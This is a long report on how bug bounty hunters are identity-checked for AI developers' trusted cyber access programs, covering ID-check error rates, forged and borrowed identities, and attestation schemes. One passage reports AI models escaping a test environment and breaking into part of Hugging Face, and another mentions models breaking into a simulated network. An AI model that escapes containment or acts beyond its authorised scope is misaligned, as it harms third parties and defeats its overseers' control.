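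Results for liveness checks fell between those for document checks and face matching. DHS tested six "active" products, which ask the user to do something, and 12 "passive" ones, which don't. Three of the active products but only one of the passive ones stopped enough attacks to meet the minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Identy's active product stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users. Paravision's passive product let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

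The spread was even wider in the first round, for which DHS recruited 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 attacks. Four products stopped all of them. The median product accepted 2% of printed and on-screen pictures, but one product accepted 88%. The statement that a vendor performs a liveness check would be true of any of these products.

### Honest people who fail

An applicant has to pass all three parts, so the rejections add up. Suppose a company combined Microblink's document check, which rejects 3.15% of genuine cases, with Shufti's face match, which rejects about 0.7%, and an active liveness product from Idemia Public Security, which met all of DHS's minimums and rejects 4.8%. If their errors were independent, about 8% of honest applicants would fail at least one part.

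That is close to the best result in a test of five complete commercial products. For *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues worked with the US General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other federal agencies. They had 3,991 people use their own phones to photograph an ID card and take a selfie for each product. The best product rejected 10.5% of these genuine users, three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%.

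The true rates may have been higher, because Fatima and colleagues counted only people who finished all five tests, and those who gave up may have had more trouble with the technology. The data are from August 2023 to April 2024, and vendors may have improved since. The results don't include how many fakes got through, so the product with the fewest rejections was not necessarily the most accurate.

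Fatima and colleagues also compared results by race, skin tone, age and gender. They called a product inequitable if its rejection rate for some group fell outside the range that chance could explain. One product rejected 15.8% of all participants, but more than 21.3% of both Black participants and participants with the darkest skin tones. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than others. The product with the lowest overall rejection rate showed no difference beyond the margin of error, so accuracy and fairness didn't conflict in that case. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that DHS similarly found that the more effective face matchers in its first round performed consistently across demographic groups.

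In DHS's first round of testing, active liveness products wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over.

A failed check is therefore weak evidence of fraud. If a product rejects 15% of genuine users on the first attempt, about 150 of every 1,000 honest researchers would fail at first. An AI developer that treated a first failure as suspicious would mostly suspect people with bad lighting, unusual documents or older phones, and with some products it would suspect Black researchers more often than other researchers.

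### Forgeries made with AI

In February 2026, Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty to running OnlyFake, a website that sold digital pictures of fake identity documents. According to the Justice Department's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers generated at least about 10,000 of these pictures between 2021 and 2024. The site offered driver's licenses for all 50 US states and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. He faced up to 15 years in prison, and his sentencing was scheduled for June 2026.

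Researchers disagree about whether AI generated OnlyFake's documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document forgery and its detection, describes them as AI-generated. The site claimed to use "neural networks", but the Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention AI. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) suspects that OnlyFake mostly filled in templates with ordinary image editing, and perhaps used AI for portraits and finishing touches.

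Vinogradov also asked several publicly available image models to produce identity documents and examined the results as a document expert would. The models copied the general look of a document but not the traces left by real printing methods, materials and security features. He concludes that people may be overestimating the risk that AI forgeries could pass a forensic examination.

This is only partly reassuring. Vinogradov judged some images by eye and didn't measure how often they would pass a commercial check, and image models released since January 2026 may do better. A fake can also pass a check without convincing a forensic expert. Vinogradov cites press reports that OnlyFake's documents passed checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies. Most of the products in DHS's second round accepted too many fakes, and that result doesn't depend on AI having made them. AI's main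 effect so far may be to make passable fakes cheaper and available to people with no skill at forgery.

Other evidence in the survey is less relevant than it seems. The North Korean hacking group Kimsuky reportedly used AI to forge South Korean military ID cards in 2025, but it used them to deceive people by email, not to pass an identity check. Of the organizations surveyed in India, 69% considered their own checks inadequate against AI-generated documents, a figure that reflects their concern rather than how many fakes they had accepted.

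There is less evidence about AI-made video, because Biometric Update's accounts of the DHS liveness tests give no separate error rate for it. The tests also covered presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a false face. Feeding a video into the verification software in place of the camera's picture is a different kind of attack, so even Identy's perfect score doesn't show that its product would stop it.

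### Oleksandr Didenko's 871 identities

Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv ran a website called Upworksell, where remote technology workers abroad could buy or rent identities to use on American freelance platforms. Some customers were North Koreans earning money for a government under US sanctions. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* reports that Didenko managed as many as 871 identities and that the workers used them to get jobs at 40 US companies.

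Prosecutors alleged in their original complaint that Didenko also provided accounts on three freelance hiring platforms and with three money transmitters, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024). He paid people in the United States to keep computers in their homes for the workers, with about 79 computers at one point. CyberScoop's *Ukrainian sentenced to 5 years in prison* reports that he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts, including email and social media accounts, which is nearly three for each identity.

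The number of real people behind those identities is less clear. An FBI official put the number of victims in the hundreds. The Record's *Ukrainian national gets 5-year sentence* mentions at least 18 people whose identities were stolen, 13 of whom ended up with false tax liabilities. One was a disabled woman who said the theft had affected her Social Security and food stamp benefits.

Polish police arrested Didenko in May 2024, and Poland extradited him that December. He pleaded guilty in November 2025 to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. On February 19, 2026, Judge Randolph Moss sentenced him to 60 months in prison, followed by 12 months of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $46,547.28 in restitution. Didenko also agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

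The case shows that a payer can hold several records that agree and still have the wrong person. HackerOne's matching-name rules are a good obstacle for somebody who has their own passport and a cousin's bank account, but a much weaker one for a customer who gets a work profile and a payment account in the same borrowed name from one supplier. Employers reported much of the workers' pay to the IRS under the names of real Americans, so a check that names matched taxpayer numbers could have passed too. Sanctions screening would have checked those Americans' names and found nothing, even though the money was going to North Korea.

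### Why a better document check would not have been enough

Better document checks would have caught part of Didenko's business. Prosecutors said he had helped create fake passports, and a product as good as Microblink's might have stopped many of them. But they also said he had hired people to pose as the worker to employers, and the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme* describes some of the identities as "borrowed". Someone who agrees to lend an identity may have a genuine document and a face that matches it. Didenko's customers could also get an account he had already set up, so any sign-up check was over before they used it.

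There are clearer examples of genuine account owners passing identity checks. In *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters*, Heiner studied documents and conversations belonging to remote workers he links to North Korea. He is a researcher with the Security Alliance, which tracks threats to the cryptocurrency industry. He found that the workers recruited people to open accounts on freelance sites such as Upwork, complete the identity check themselves and then hand over control. The worker usually kept 80% of the earnings and the owner 20%.

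The owners came from Ukraine, the Philippines, the United States and elsewhere. Many seemed to have low incomes, and some apparently didn't understand what they were taking part in. Heiner found his cases by following particular operators, so they can't show how common the practice is. The link to North Korea is his own judgment rather than a court's finding.

Upwork asks users to hold their ID next to their face, which these owners could do. Even an error-free document check would have approved them. Heiner recommends asking people to hold the document in a specified way because this makes forgery harder, but a genuine owner could easily comply. HackerOne's ban on having someone else complete the check wouldn't apply, since the right person completed it, but the owner would be breaking the separate rule against sharing an account.

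### What repeat checks can add

A second check works better against a sale than against a rental. HackerOne's annual check should stop somebody who has bought Ana's account. But if she rented it out for a fifth of the bounties, she would have a good reason to come back and pass the check. That would renew the approval of an account she hadn't used for a year.

Surprise checks can make it harder to lend an identity. A lender who knows the date of the next check can plan for it, while one who has to appear within the hour may miss it, perhaps because they are asleep in another time zone. HackerOne's right to ask for a new check at any time is therefore more useful here than its annual deadline. But frequent surprise checks would inconvenience every honest researcher, and at the rejection rates that Fatima and colleagues measured, many would fail through no fault of their own. Surprise checks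 would make more sense for a sensitive request or an account that has started to look odd.

Some freelance platforms already repeat their identity checks. Comparitech reports that Guru may ask for verification on an ongoing basis, and that Upwork effectively made many existing freelancers verify again when it introduced video calls. No one seems to have published how many lent accounts such checks have caught.

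### What account activity can add

Upwork blocked one of the accounts in Heiner's report after it had logged at least 19 hours of work. Those hours were implausible for one person and exposed a problem that the identity check could not find, because the owner was real and the ID was genuine.

An AI developer couldn't simply copy that rule. AI agents can work for many hours without human help, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the AI Security Institute's test. A long session from an approved account might mean only that the researcher had started a task and left it running overnight.

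Links between accounts could be more useful. Didenko ran hundreds of identities as one business, and prosecutors found that he had sent 175 payments to accounts in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Without examining passports more closely, a company that compares accounts may notice that supposedly unrelated people send their money to the same place or log in from the same computer. This can expose a large operation that reuses payout accounts and computers, but not a researcher who lends an account to one friend.

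Location is a poorer signal. The computers that Didenko's associates hosted were in ordinary homes in Virginia, Tennessee and California, where an American freelancer might well live. A rule that flagged unexpected locations could miss a rented account and block an honest researcher who uses a VPN.

Stronger logins, such as hardware passkeys for AI accounts, help protect an account against theft, but an owner who wants to share it can share the device too. A change in the kind of work may be better evidence that someone else is using the account. If Ana has spent two years testing websites and her account is suddenly used to ask an AI model about industrial control systems, she may have taken a new job, or someone else may be asking. The developer can find out by asking her to verify again and explain the project, a step that the change justifies much more easily than a ban.

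### Has this happened on a bug bounty platform?

There appears to be no public record of a comparable case on a bug bounty platform. Didenko's customers used freelance hiring sites, where the identities helped them pass as American workers. Bounty programs accept reports from most of the world, so hunters elsewhere usually gain nothing by pretending to live in the United States. Bounties are also irregular, so a share of them is less attractive to someone lending an identity than a share of a salary. People banned by a platform or excluded by sanctions would have more reason to borrow an account.

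Someone may have used a borrowed account even though there is no public case of it. If they sent in valid reports and followed each program's rules, nobody would have much reason to complain, and platforms don't have to announce whom they ban or why. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both prohibit account sharing, but companies often write such rules as a precaution, so the rules aren't evidence that sharing has happened.

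## OpenAI and Anthropic: what they ask of a bug bounty hunter

Ana has already shown her passport to Veriff for HackerOne and to Jumio for Bugcrowd. She now wants an AI model to help her write the proof of concept for her next report, but the ordinary versions of the leading models keep refusing. She can apply to the trusted access programs run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies will ask for her ID again, this time through Persona, and will offer her only their lowest level of access, because they keep the higher levels for organizations.

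### OpenAI's program since February

OpenAI began its program as a pilot on February 5, 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that both defenders and attackers might make. Researchers who needed more permissive models than the pilot offered could ask to join a separate, invitation-only program.

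According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the program had two levels above ordinary access by June. The lower level gave access to a less restricted GPT-5.5, which OpenAI considered enough for most defenders. The higher level gave access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized model for people whose authorized work includes attacking systems.

In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models, and Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) offered both levels to approved individuals and organizations. OpenAI now accepts applications for Red only from organizations, so Ana can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception.

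### Ana applies for Daybreak Blue

Ana must be at least 18 and have a paid ChatGPT plan. OpenAI also requires her to secure her account before it looks at her passport.

Ana first turns on Advanced Account Security, which requires at least two secure ways to sign in. For Daybreak, one of them must be a hardware security key, a small device that she plugs into or holds against her computer or phone. The key stores a secret that nobody can copy off it. OpenAI then stops accepting her password and the codes it used to send by email or text message, so a thief who tricks her into typing her password on a fake page can't use it to sign in. She saves a set of recovery keys, and OpenAI signs her out everywhere so that she has to sign in again the new way.

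A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because software can copy it to other devices. OpenAI also checks signed information from the hardware key about its model, and currently rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120. The August announcement required hardware keys from September 1, but OpenAI's help pages gave existing users until October 1. People without a hardware key can still use ChatGPT, with the same restrictions as everybody else.

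Ana reaches the identity check only after that. Biometric Update reports that Persona runs it, and that it includes a government ID check, KYC checks and other "trust signals" such as device health. Device health probably means signs of tampering with the phone or computer, which could matter for a security researcher whose work involves tampering with devices. OpenAI doesn't explain what the KYC checks add to the ID check, so Ana can't tell whether they include sanctions screening.

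After the identity check, Ana chooses which of her hardware keys to use for Daybreak and waits for a decision. Besides identity, OpenAI considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more broadly. It may ask what defensive work the applicant wants to do. OpenAI doesn't mention bounty profiles in its published rules, but a long record of accepted reports would be an obvious way for Ana to show that her work helps others.

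This order means that some applicants spend money before OpenAI refuses them. Ana has to pay for a plan and buy a hardware key before she finds out whether Persona can read her passport. The order makes sense for OpenAI, because confirming that an account belongs to Ana achieves little if a thief can take it over the next day.

Unlike HackerOne's annual check, the hardware key also gives OpenAI evidence at each sign-in that somebody has the registered device, but Ana could still lend the key along with the account.

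### When OpenAI refuses

OpenAI repeatedly warns that passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval, so it can still turn Ana down after Persona accepts her passport. This is reasonable, since the passport establishes only who she is, but OpenAI gives refused applicants very little information they can act on.

If Ana fails, she can try again only if the verification page offers another attempt. OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision, grant access or reveal anything about the checks behind it. She may not be able to find out whether her photograph was blurred, Persona didn't recognize her document, or OpenAI thought she was dangerous. At the rejection rates that Fatima and colleagues measured for commercial ID checks, many of those who fail would be honest.

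OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and says it can't approve accounts elsewhere under its current identity and eligibility requirements. Its help pages don't list the excluded regions or give the reason for each exclusion. Sanctions might explain some exclusions, and a lack of documents that Persona can check might explain others. A hunter in an excluded region can't apply, even with a long record of valid reports.

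OpenAI also found a technical problem in its own verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and emailed their owners to ask them to verify again. It apologized but said that reapplying didn't guarantee they would regain access. OpenAI hasn't said what the problem was or how many accounts it affected. Removing access was the cautious choice if the process had approved people it shouldn't have, but users who had done nothing wrong lost a tool they might have been using every day and had to go through the whole review again to get it back.

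### What Blue lets a hunter do

OpenAI restricts security work in two ways. Separate software screens requests and can block them before the model answers, and the model is trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI said in August that Blue removes the screening, but it now warns on its help pages that approved users may still run into some blocks. The model also still refuses some requests, and OpenAI gives the example of penetration testing on production systems, meaning systems in live use.

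This is a problem for Ana, because most bug bounty work is testing live websites. The shop's site is a production system. Its bounty program gives her permission to test it, but the model may refuse anyway.

OpenAI compared the tiers using advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a system or combining several flaws into one attack. The table shows how often each model did what it was asked.

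| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

If Ana sent 200 requests like these, she could expect about three answers without approval and four with Blue, which would require her passport, a hardware key and an application. An organization with Red would get 190.

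That test puts Blue at a disadvantage, because OpenAI chose the kind of requests that Red is meant for. Blue is for tasks such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and it may help a great deal with those. The figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models in the program may fulfill more of these requests. But OpenAI lists proof-of-concept exploit development among the uses of Red, and a bounty program wants a proof of concept from Ana.

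OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for approved Blue users. An individual hunter with Blue access still gets the standard safeguards on the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network. A Blue user can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only inside a workspace that OpenAI has approved for Red. So if Ana took a job with an approved security company, the same level of personal access could give her a more capable assistant, because OpenAI would also have vetted her employer.

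### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic, by contrast, divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers on October 6, 2026. The program previously had one tier and covered some Opus and Sonnet models. Through a separate program, Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given a group of organizations that protect critical software access to Claude Mythos, its most capable line for security work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's generally available models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work.

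Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current rules.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, assessing and confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | No default limit for organizations; an individual's access covers only that person |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 |
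| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organizations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Running a power company isn't enough to qualify, because most operators of critical systems can do the defensive work they need with the lowest tier.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (overwhelming a system so that others can't use it), mass destruction of data and anything that causes physical damage. It also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose, but this won't screen out competent criminals, because they won't reveal their purpose.

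Ana can have Defense Access, and it seems to suit her better than Daybreak Blue. Anthropic lists bug bounty hunters among the people Defense Access is for. It also permits independent bounty research in every tier, as long as the hunter follows the bounty program's rules and isn't working for a client. Every tier includes the Mythos models, though people on the cheapest paid plan have to buy extra credits to use them.

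Anthropic therefore gives individuals its strongest models for a limited range of tasks, while OpenAI relaxes restrictions for individuals only on its less capable models. Anthropic's approach depends more on distinguishing between kinds of request. If Ana wants to confirm that one customer can read another's orders, that is probably "validation", which Defense Access covers. If she wants to use the flaw to take control of the shop's server, that looks like exploit development, which falls under Red Team Access. But bounty programs often pay more when a hunter demonstrates greater impact, so an honest hunter has a reason to move from the first task to the second. Anthropic doesn't say exactly where it draws the line, and it warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

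### Ana applies to Anthropic

Anthropic asks an individual to verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the program's terms. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which leaves little time to investigate applicants.

The ID check resembles HackerOne's. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires Ana to have the physical document and a phone with a camera. Persona won't accept a photocopy, a scan, a photo of a photo or a driver's license stored on a phone. She "may be asked" to take a live selfie, so an outsider can't assume that everyone has taken one, as with HackerOne. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who she is and not to train its models.

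Ana would have a better chance of recovering from a failed check at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic allows several attempts, suggests retaking the photograph in better light or trying another document, and offers a form for people who still can't pass. If it rejects her application, she can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This helps people whose passports photograph badly, but it also gives an impostor more chances, and Anthropic hasn't published a limit on how often someone can reapply.

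Anthropic's rules on an individual's account security are less strict, or at least less clear. In its rules for Defense Access, Anthropic tells organizations to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a code that lets software use an account without a person signing in, so anyone who has one can send requests as its owner. If Ana sold a key, the buyer could use it for at most a week before needing another from her.

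From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and stop allowing long-lived API keys. A hardware key like the one OpenAI requires would normally meet the first requirement. But Anthropic wrote both requirements mostly for organizations with administrators and doesn't explain how they will apply to an individual hunter on a personal plan.

### The bounty profile as evidence

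Bounty records play a small part in Anthropic's program. Anthropic advises applicants who want a faster review to make sure that every link works and is publicly visible, "including bug bounty profiles". So Ana can send a link to tidepool's HackerOne page.

Anyone could make up a description of their work, but her record of accepted reports supports hers. Her profile also shows that HackerOne hasn't banned her.

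Anthropic doesn't require a profile, a minimum score or a minimum number of reports. A beginner with no record can apply with a passport and a description of the work. This is fair to beginners, who may need the help most, but someone with Defense Access may never have found a flaw.

Anthropic also wants the name on the evidence to match the person it is verifying, which is a problem for Ana. The name on her passport is Ana Duarte, but the name on her profile is tidepool, and the green badge doesn't show an outsider that both belong to the same person. She could add her real name to the profile, but then everyone would know it, including the shop and her rivals. Many hunters use pseudonyms to avoid that.

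A matching name doesn't prove that the applicant owns the profile either. Another Ana Duarte could send the same link, and so could someone who had a false passport made in her name after reading the profile. Anthropic could ask the applicant to show control of the account, for instance by putting a code on the page for an hour, but its published rules don't describe such a test. The risk may be tolerable for a level of access that doesn't require a bounty record, but it would be much less tolerable if an outstanding record could earn an individual permission to develop exploits.

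The choice would be starker for Meera, whom the project that paid her knows only as monsoon. To use her record as monsoon in an application, she would have to connect it to her legal name, at least in Anthropic's files.

### The shop can apply for what Ana cannot

The shop could use its bounty program to help qualify for Red Team Access. An organization applying on behalf of its in-house red team, the employees who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must prove that it has a serious security program. As proof, Anthropic accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current certificate under one of two recognized security standards, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months.

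This is decent evidence, because a public program is easy to look up and hard to invent at short notice. An organization that has paid strangers for a year to find its flaws presumably wants them fixed. But the program shows what outsiders can do, and it reveals very little about the shop's own employees. Anthropic therefore asks for more:

- The team's name, its lead and its approximate size.
- Confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
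- Evidence of skill, which can be professional certifications, public research or a redacted report from an internal test.

Ana's reports help make the shop's bounty program worth citing, yet the shop's employees can get help with writing exploits and she can't. The shop couldn't add her to its account, because Anthropic limits Red Team Access to people on the team named in the application. If an organization relies on outside testers, Anthropic tells the testing firm to submit its own application.

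Anthropic has reasons to prefer the organization. The shop owns the systems it will attack, so it can authorize the testing itself. It can also lose its access, its reputation and perhaps its customers if an employee misuses the model. Ana tests other people's systems under rules that vary by program, and Anthropic would have to trust that she has read them.

She might still qualify by setting up a testing firm. A firm can qualify with one of several proofs in its own name, such as a recognized testing accreditation or a recent CVE credit. CVE is the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities, and its entries can name whoever found each flaw. A flaw in a single shop's website normally doesn't get an entry, but one in software that many companies install usually can. A firm without any of these proofs needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services,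 two certified testers, and a recent test report, work contract or client reference.

Ana has no colleague with a certificate, but she could find a flaw in a popular program and have the catalog credit her company. Anthropic doesn't set a minimum size or age for firms with such a credit, though it warns that meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval. HackerOne would still treat her as an individual, and Anthropic may do the same when reviewing her application. Anthropic aims to review applications in two weeks but currently takes longer because of high demand.

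Red Team Access also requires background checks, but Anthropic asks the organization to attest that it has them. Anthropic doesn't say it will run the checks itself, and its help page doesn't specify which records they must cover or how many years back they must go. For HackerOne's Clear tier, an outside company runs the checks. An attestation is probably sufficient from a large employer with a personnel department, but if Ana were her company's only employee, she would be vouching for herself.

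OpenAI's requirements for Red are harder to compare because OpenAI publishes fewer of its criteria. It mentions separate approval, stronger verification and additional access controls, but doesn't list the kinds of proof it accepts. Users approved for Red still need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model.

### Permission to test a particular system

Both developers limit approved users to systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI adds that "dual-use" activity becomes abuse if the user acts without authorization or exceeds it. A bounty program's scope should count as permission, as long as Ana stays within it.

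A bug bounty hunter applies for access before she does most of her tests, so when OpenAI or Anthropic approves her in December, neither can know which site she will be testing in March. The published rules don't require an individual to name each target or supply the bounty program's scope. If she tells the model that a website belongs to a HackerOne program, it may have to rely on her claim or look up the program's page.

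According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained its newest security model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that the training included a simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models and code. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, said customers worried about something similar happening while they tested their own companies.

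This should protect an honest user from a model that accesses someone else's server. It protects less against a dishonest user, who sets the scope and can lie about it. Individual hunters can't apply for GPT-6 Cyber.

### What the developers keep and watch

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for Claude without its filters. This is accurate about the surveillance but overstates the other side, because every tier keeps some filters. Anthropic requires everyone in the program, except organizations that already have an exemption, to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, people also review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic says the program isn't generally available through one of Amazon's services because that service doesn't yet support such reviews.

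OpenAI monitors approved users too, and approval for Daybreak doesn't include a promise to delete their data immediately. Johnson says OpenAI has added monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber and has the model check in with the company more often when somebody requests something risky.

Retained sessions would help a model's developer trace an exploit to the user who wrote it, which a name alone can't do. Suppose somebody attacks the shop with an exploit that an approved user wrote with the model. If the shop recovers the code and sends it to the developer, the developer can search its records for a match and find the account. The developer then has the user's name, passport and history of requests. This doesn't work if the attacker rewrote the code or if the shop never recovers it.

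The same records contain sensitive information about honest work. To get help with a proof of concept, Ana must describe an unfixed flaw in the shop's website, and the AI company may keep a copy of the description. The shop's rules may forbid her to disclose the flaw to anyone else before it is fixed, and she would be wise to check whether that includes an AI company.

In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including safeguards against misuse, even if they had set their accounts not to share data. Some users were furious because they thought their work might train models that would compete with their own businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the notice concerned the use of their data to prevent abuse.

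The clarification makes the policy much easier to defend, though it came only after the complaints. Hunters make their living from flaws that nobody else has found. They will hesitate to discuss these with a model if they suspect the next version will find the same flaws for everyone. A developer that wants hunters inside its program, where it can monitor them, has to persuade them that it watches for misuse but doesn't collect their methods.

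### Losing access

Approval isn't permanent in either program. Ana can lose Daybreak Blue by turning off Advanced Account Security or removing her last qualifying hardware key. OpenAI then makes her repair the account, pass the identity check again and go through another review. A new check makes sense then, because a change in how somebody signs in is one of the few visible signs that an account may have changed hands.

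If Ana loses only her key, she can use another one or start an account recovery, which has a 48-hour waiting period. Starting the recovery doesn't by itself end her trusted access. But if she also loses her recovery keys, OpenAI's support staff won't let her back in, and she may lose the account for good. This is harsh, but it also means an impostor can't persuade an employee to hand over her account.

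Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing access may be the most useful option, because it lets Anthropic respond to ambiguous activity without cutting off someone who might have a good explanation.

Anthropic's ID check should make it harder for an expelled user to return under a new email address. Anthropic promises not to share identity data beyond its fraud prevention partners unless the law requires it, which protects Ana from having her passport shared more widely. But if Anthropic removed someone for attacking a website, OpenAI wouldn't ordinarily find out, and that person could show Persona the same passport again and apply for Daybreak Blue.

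## Passing a platform's check on to an AI developer

By the time Ana has applied to both AI developers, she has shown her passport four times: to Veriff for HackerOne, to Jumio for Bugcrowd, and to Persona for OpenAI and again for Anthropic. HackerOne could save her the last two checks by sending each developer an attestation, a statement that the person behind tidepool has already passed an identity check. The technology for this is fairly ordinary. The harder questions are what HackerOne should vouch for, what the law lets it pass on, and how much a developer learns from the attestation.

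### No platform seems to do this yet

No bounty platform appears to attest to an AI developer that a researcher has passed its check. HackerOne works with Anthropic and OpenAI, but for other purposes. It joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in July. According to Salivio (2026), in *HackerOne joins Anthropic cyber defence AI programme*, HackerOne uses Claude Mythos 5 only on its own systems and products, not on customers' programs. In September, HackerOne (2026) announced that customers could turn on OpenAI's cyber models in three of its products, which look for flaws and suggest fixes, but the announcement included nothing for bounty hunters.

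OpenAI lets approved partners such as IBM and CrowdStrike use Daybreak models in their work for customers. But OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the partner and doesn't pass to the customer, so a partner can't get a customer an account by vouching for them.

The two developers also make separate decisions about the same person. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complained that Anthropic had approved them instantly while OpenAI kept refusing, even after Persona's check succeeded. A teammate got through after a few tries on different devices. This is only one person's account, and the researcher suspected a bug. Anthropic doesn't even carry its own approval from someone's Claude account to their Claude Console account, which people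 use to build software on its models. It treats the two as separate organizations, and each needs its own application.

### Published proposals for identifying AI users

Early proposals for identifying AI users applied to companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require these companies to identify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it doesn't seem to have issued a final rule. Lawfare warned that such rules could raise concerns abroad about privacy and the reach of US law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, supported the identification requirement but wanted the checks to be effective without costing providers too much.

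*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) went further, proposing watchlist searches and logs tied to each customer's identity for customers above a set amount of computing power. Ana would never reach that amount, because she pays for a subscription and rents no chips. The scheme is meant to find out who is training a powerful model, so it wouldn't identify someone who misuses a finished one.

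Other proposals deal with access to the models themselves. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* gives developers three options: promoting access, managing it, or denying it by default, depending partly on what the model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity, logging and revocation for access to the most capable systems, so that somebody is accountable for every use.

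*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) comes closest to the idea of using a bounty platform. Under its proposal, a developer, "or a third party managing the process", could grant access after KYC checks. Users might need regular reapproval, or might lose access after finishing a specific job. But the paper's example of a suitable user is a major cybersecurity provider, and its third party would decide who gets access, whereas HackerOne would only supply evidence for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI would still have to log Ana's use of the model, because HackerOne can't see it.

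### How an attestation could work

If HackerOne and OpenAI agreed to try this, Ana would start from her OpenAI account and choose HackerOne's check instead of Persona's. OpenAI would send her to HackerOne, where she would log in as tidepool. HackerOne would show her exactly what it would send OpenAI and ask for her permission.

Her login would link the two accounts by showing that whoever is using the OpenAI account also controls tidepool at that moment. But a thief with her password or somebody renting the account could also log in. HackerOne should therefore ask for a new selfie and have Veriff compare it with the one from her last check, if that check included one. This would stop a thief, but not a renter who has the owner's help.

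HackerOne would then send OpenAI a digitally signed statement, which would let OpenAI confirm that HackerOne wrote it and that nobody had altered it. A statement saying only that the hacker "passed KYC" would be too vague, since platforms use that label for very different checks. A better model is the standard form that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes for companies that sell AI chips abroad. The seller would confirm that it had screened the customer against all relevant lists, verified who owns the customer, and resolved and documented any warning signs. Specific claims like these are easier to audit and make it clearer who is at fault if one is false.

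For Ana, HackerOne's statement could cover the following.

| What HackerOne would state | Why OpenAI would want it |
|---|---|
| Which document Veriff examined, and whether it read the chip | A photographed page is weaker evidence than the chip's signed data |
| Whether Veriff compared the document with a live selfie | HackerOne's instructions require a selfie only "if requested" |
| The dates of the ID check and the latest selfie | An 11-month-old check says little about who uses the account today |
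| How many attempts failed, and whether anyone overrode a refusal | A fake document has a better chance over several attempts |
| Which sanctions lists HackerOne searched, and when | An ID check may not include a search |
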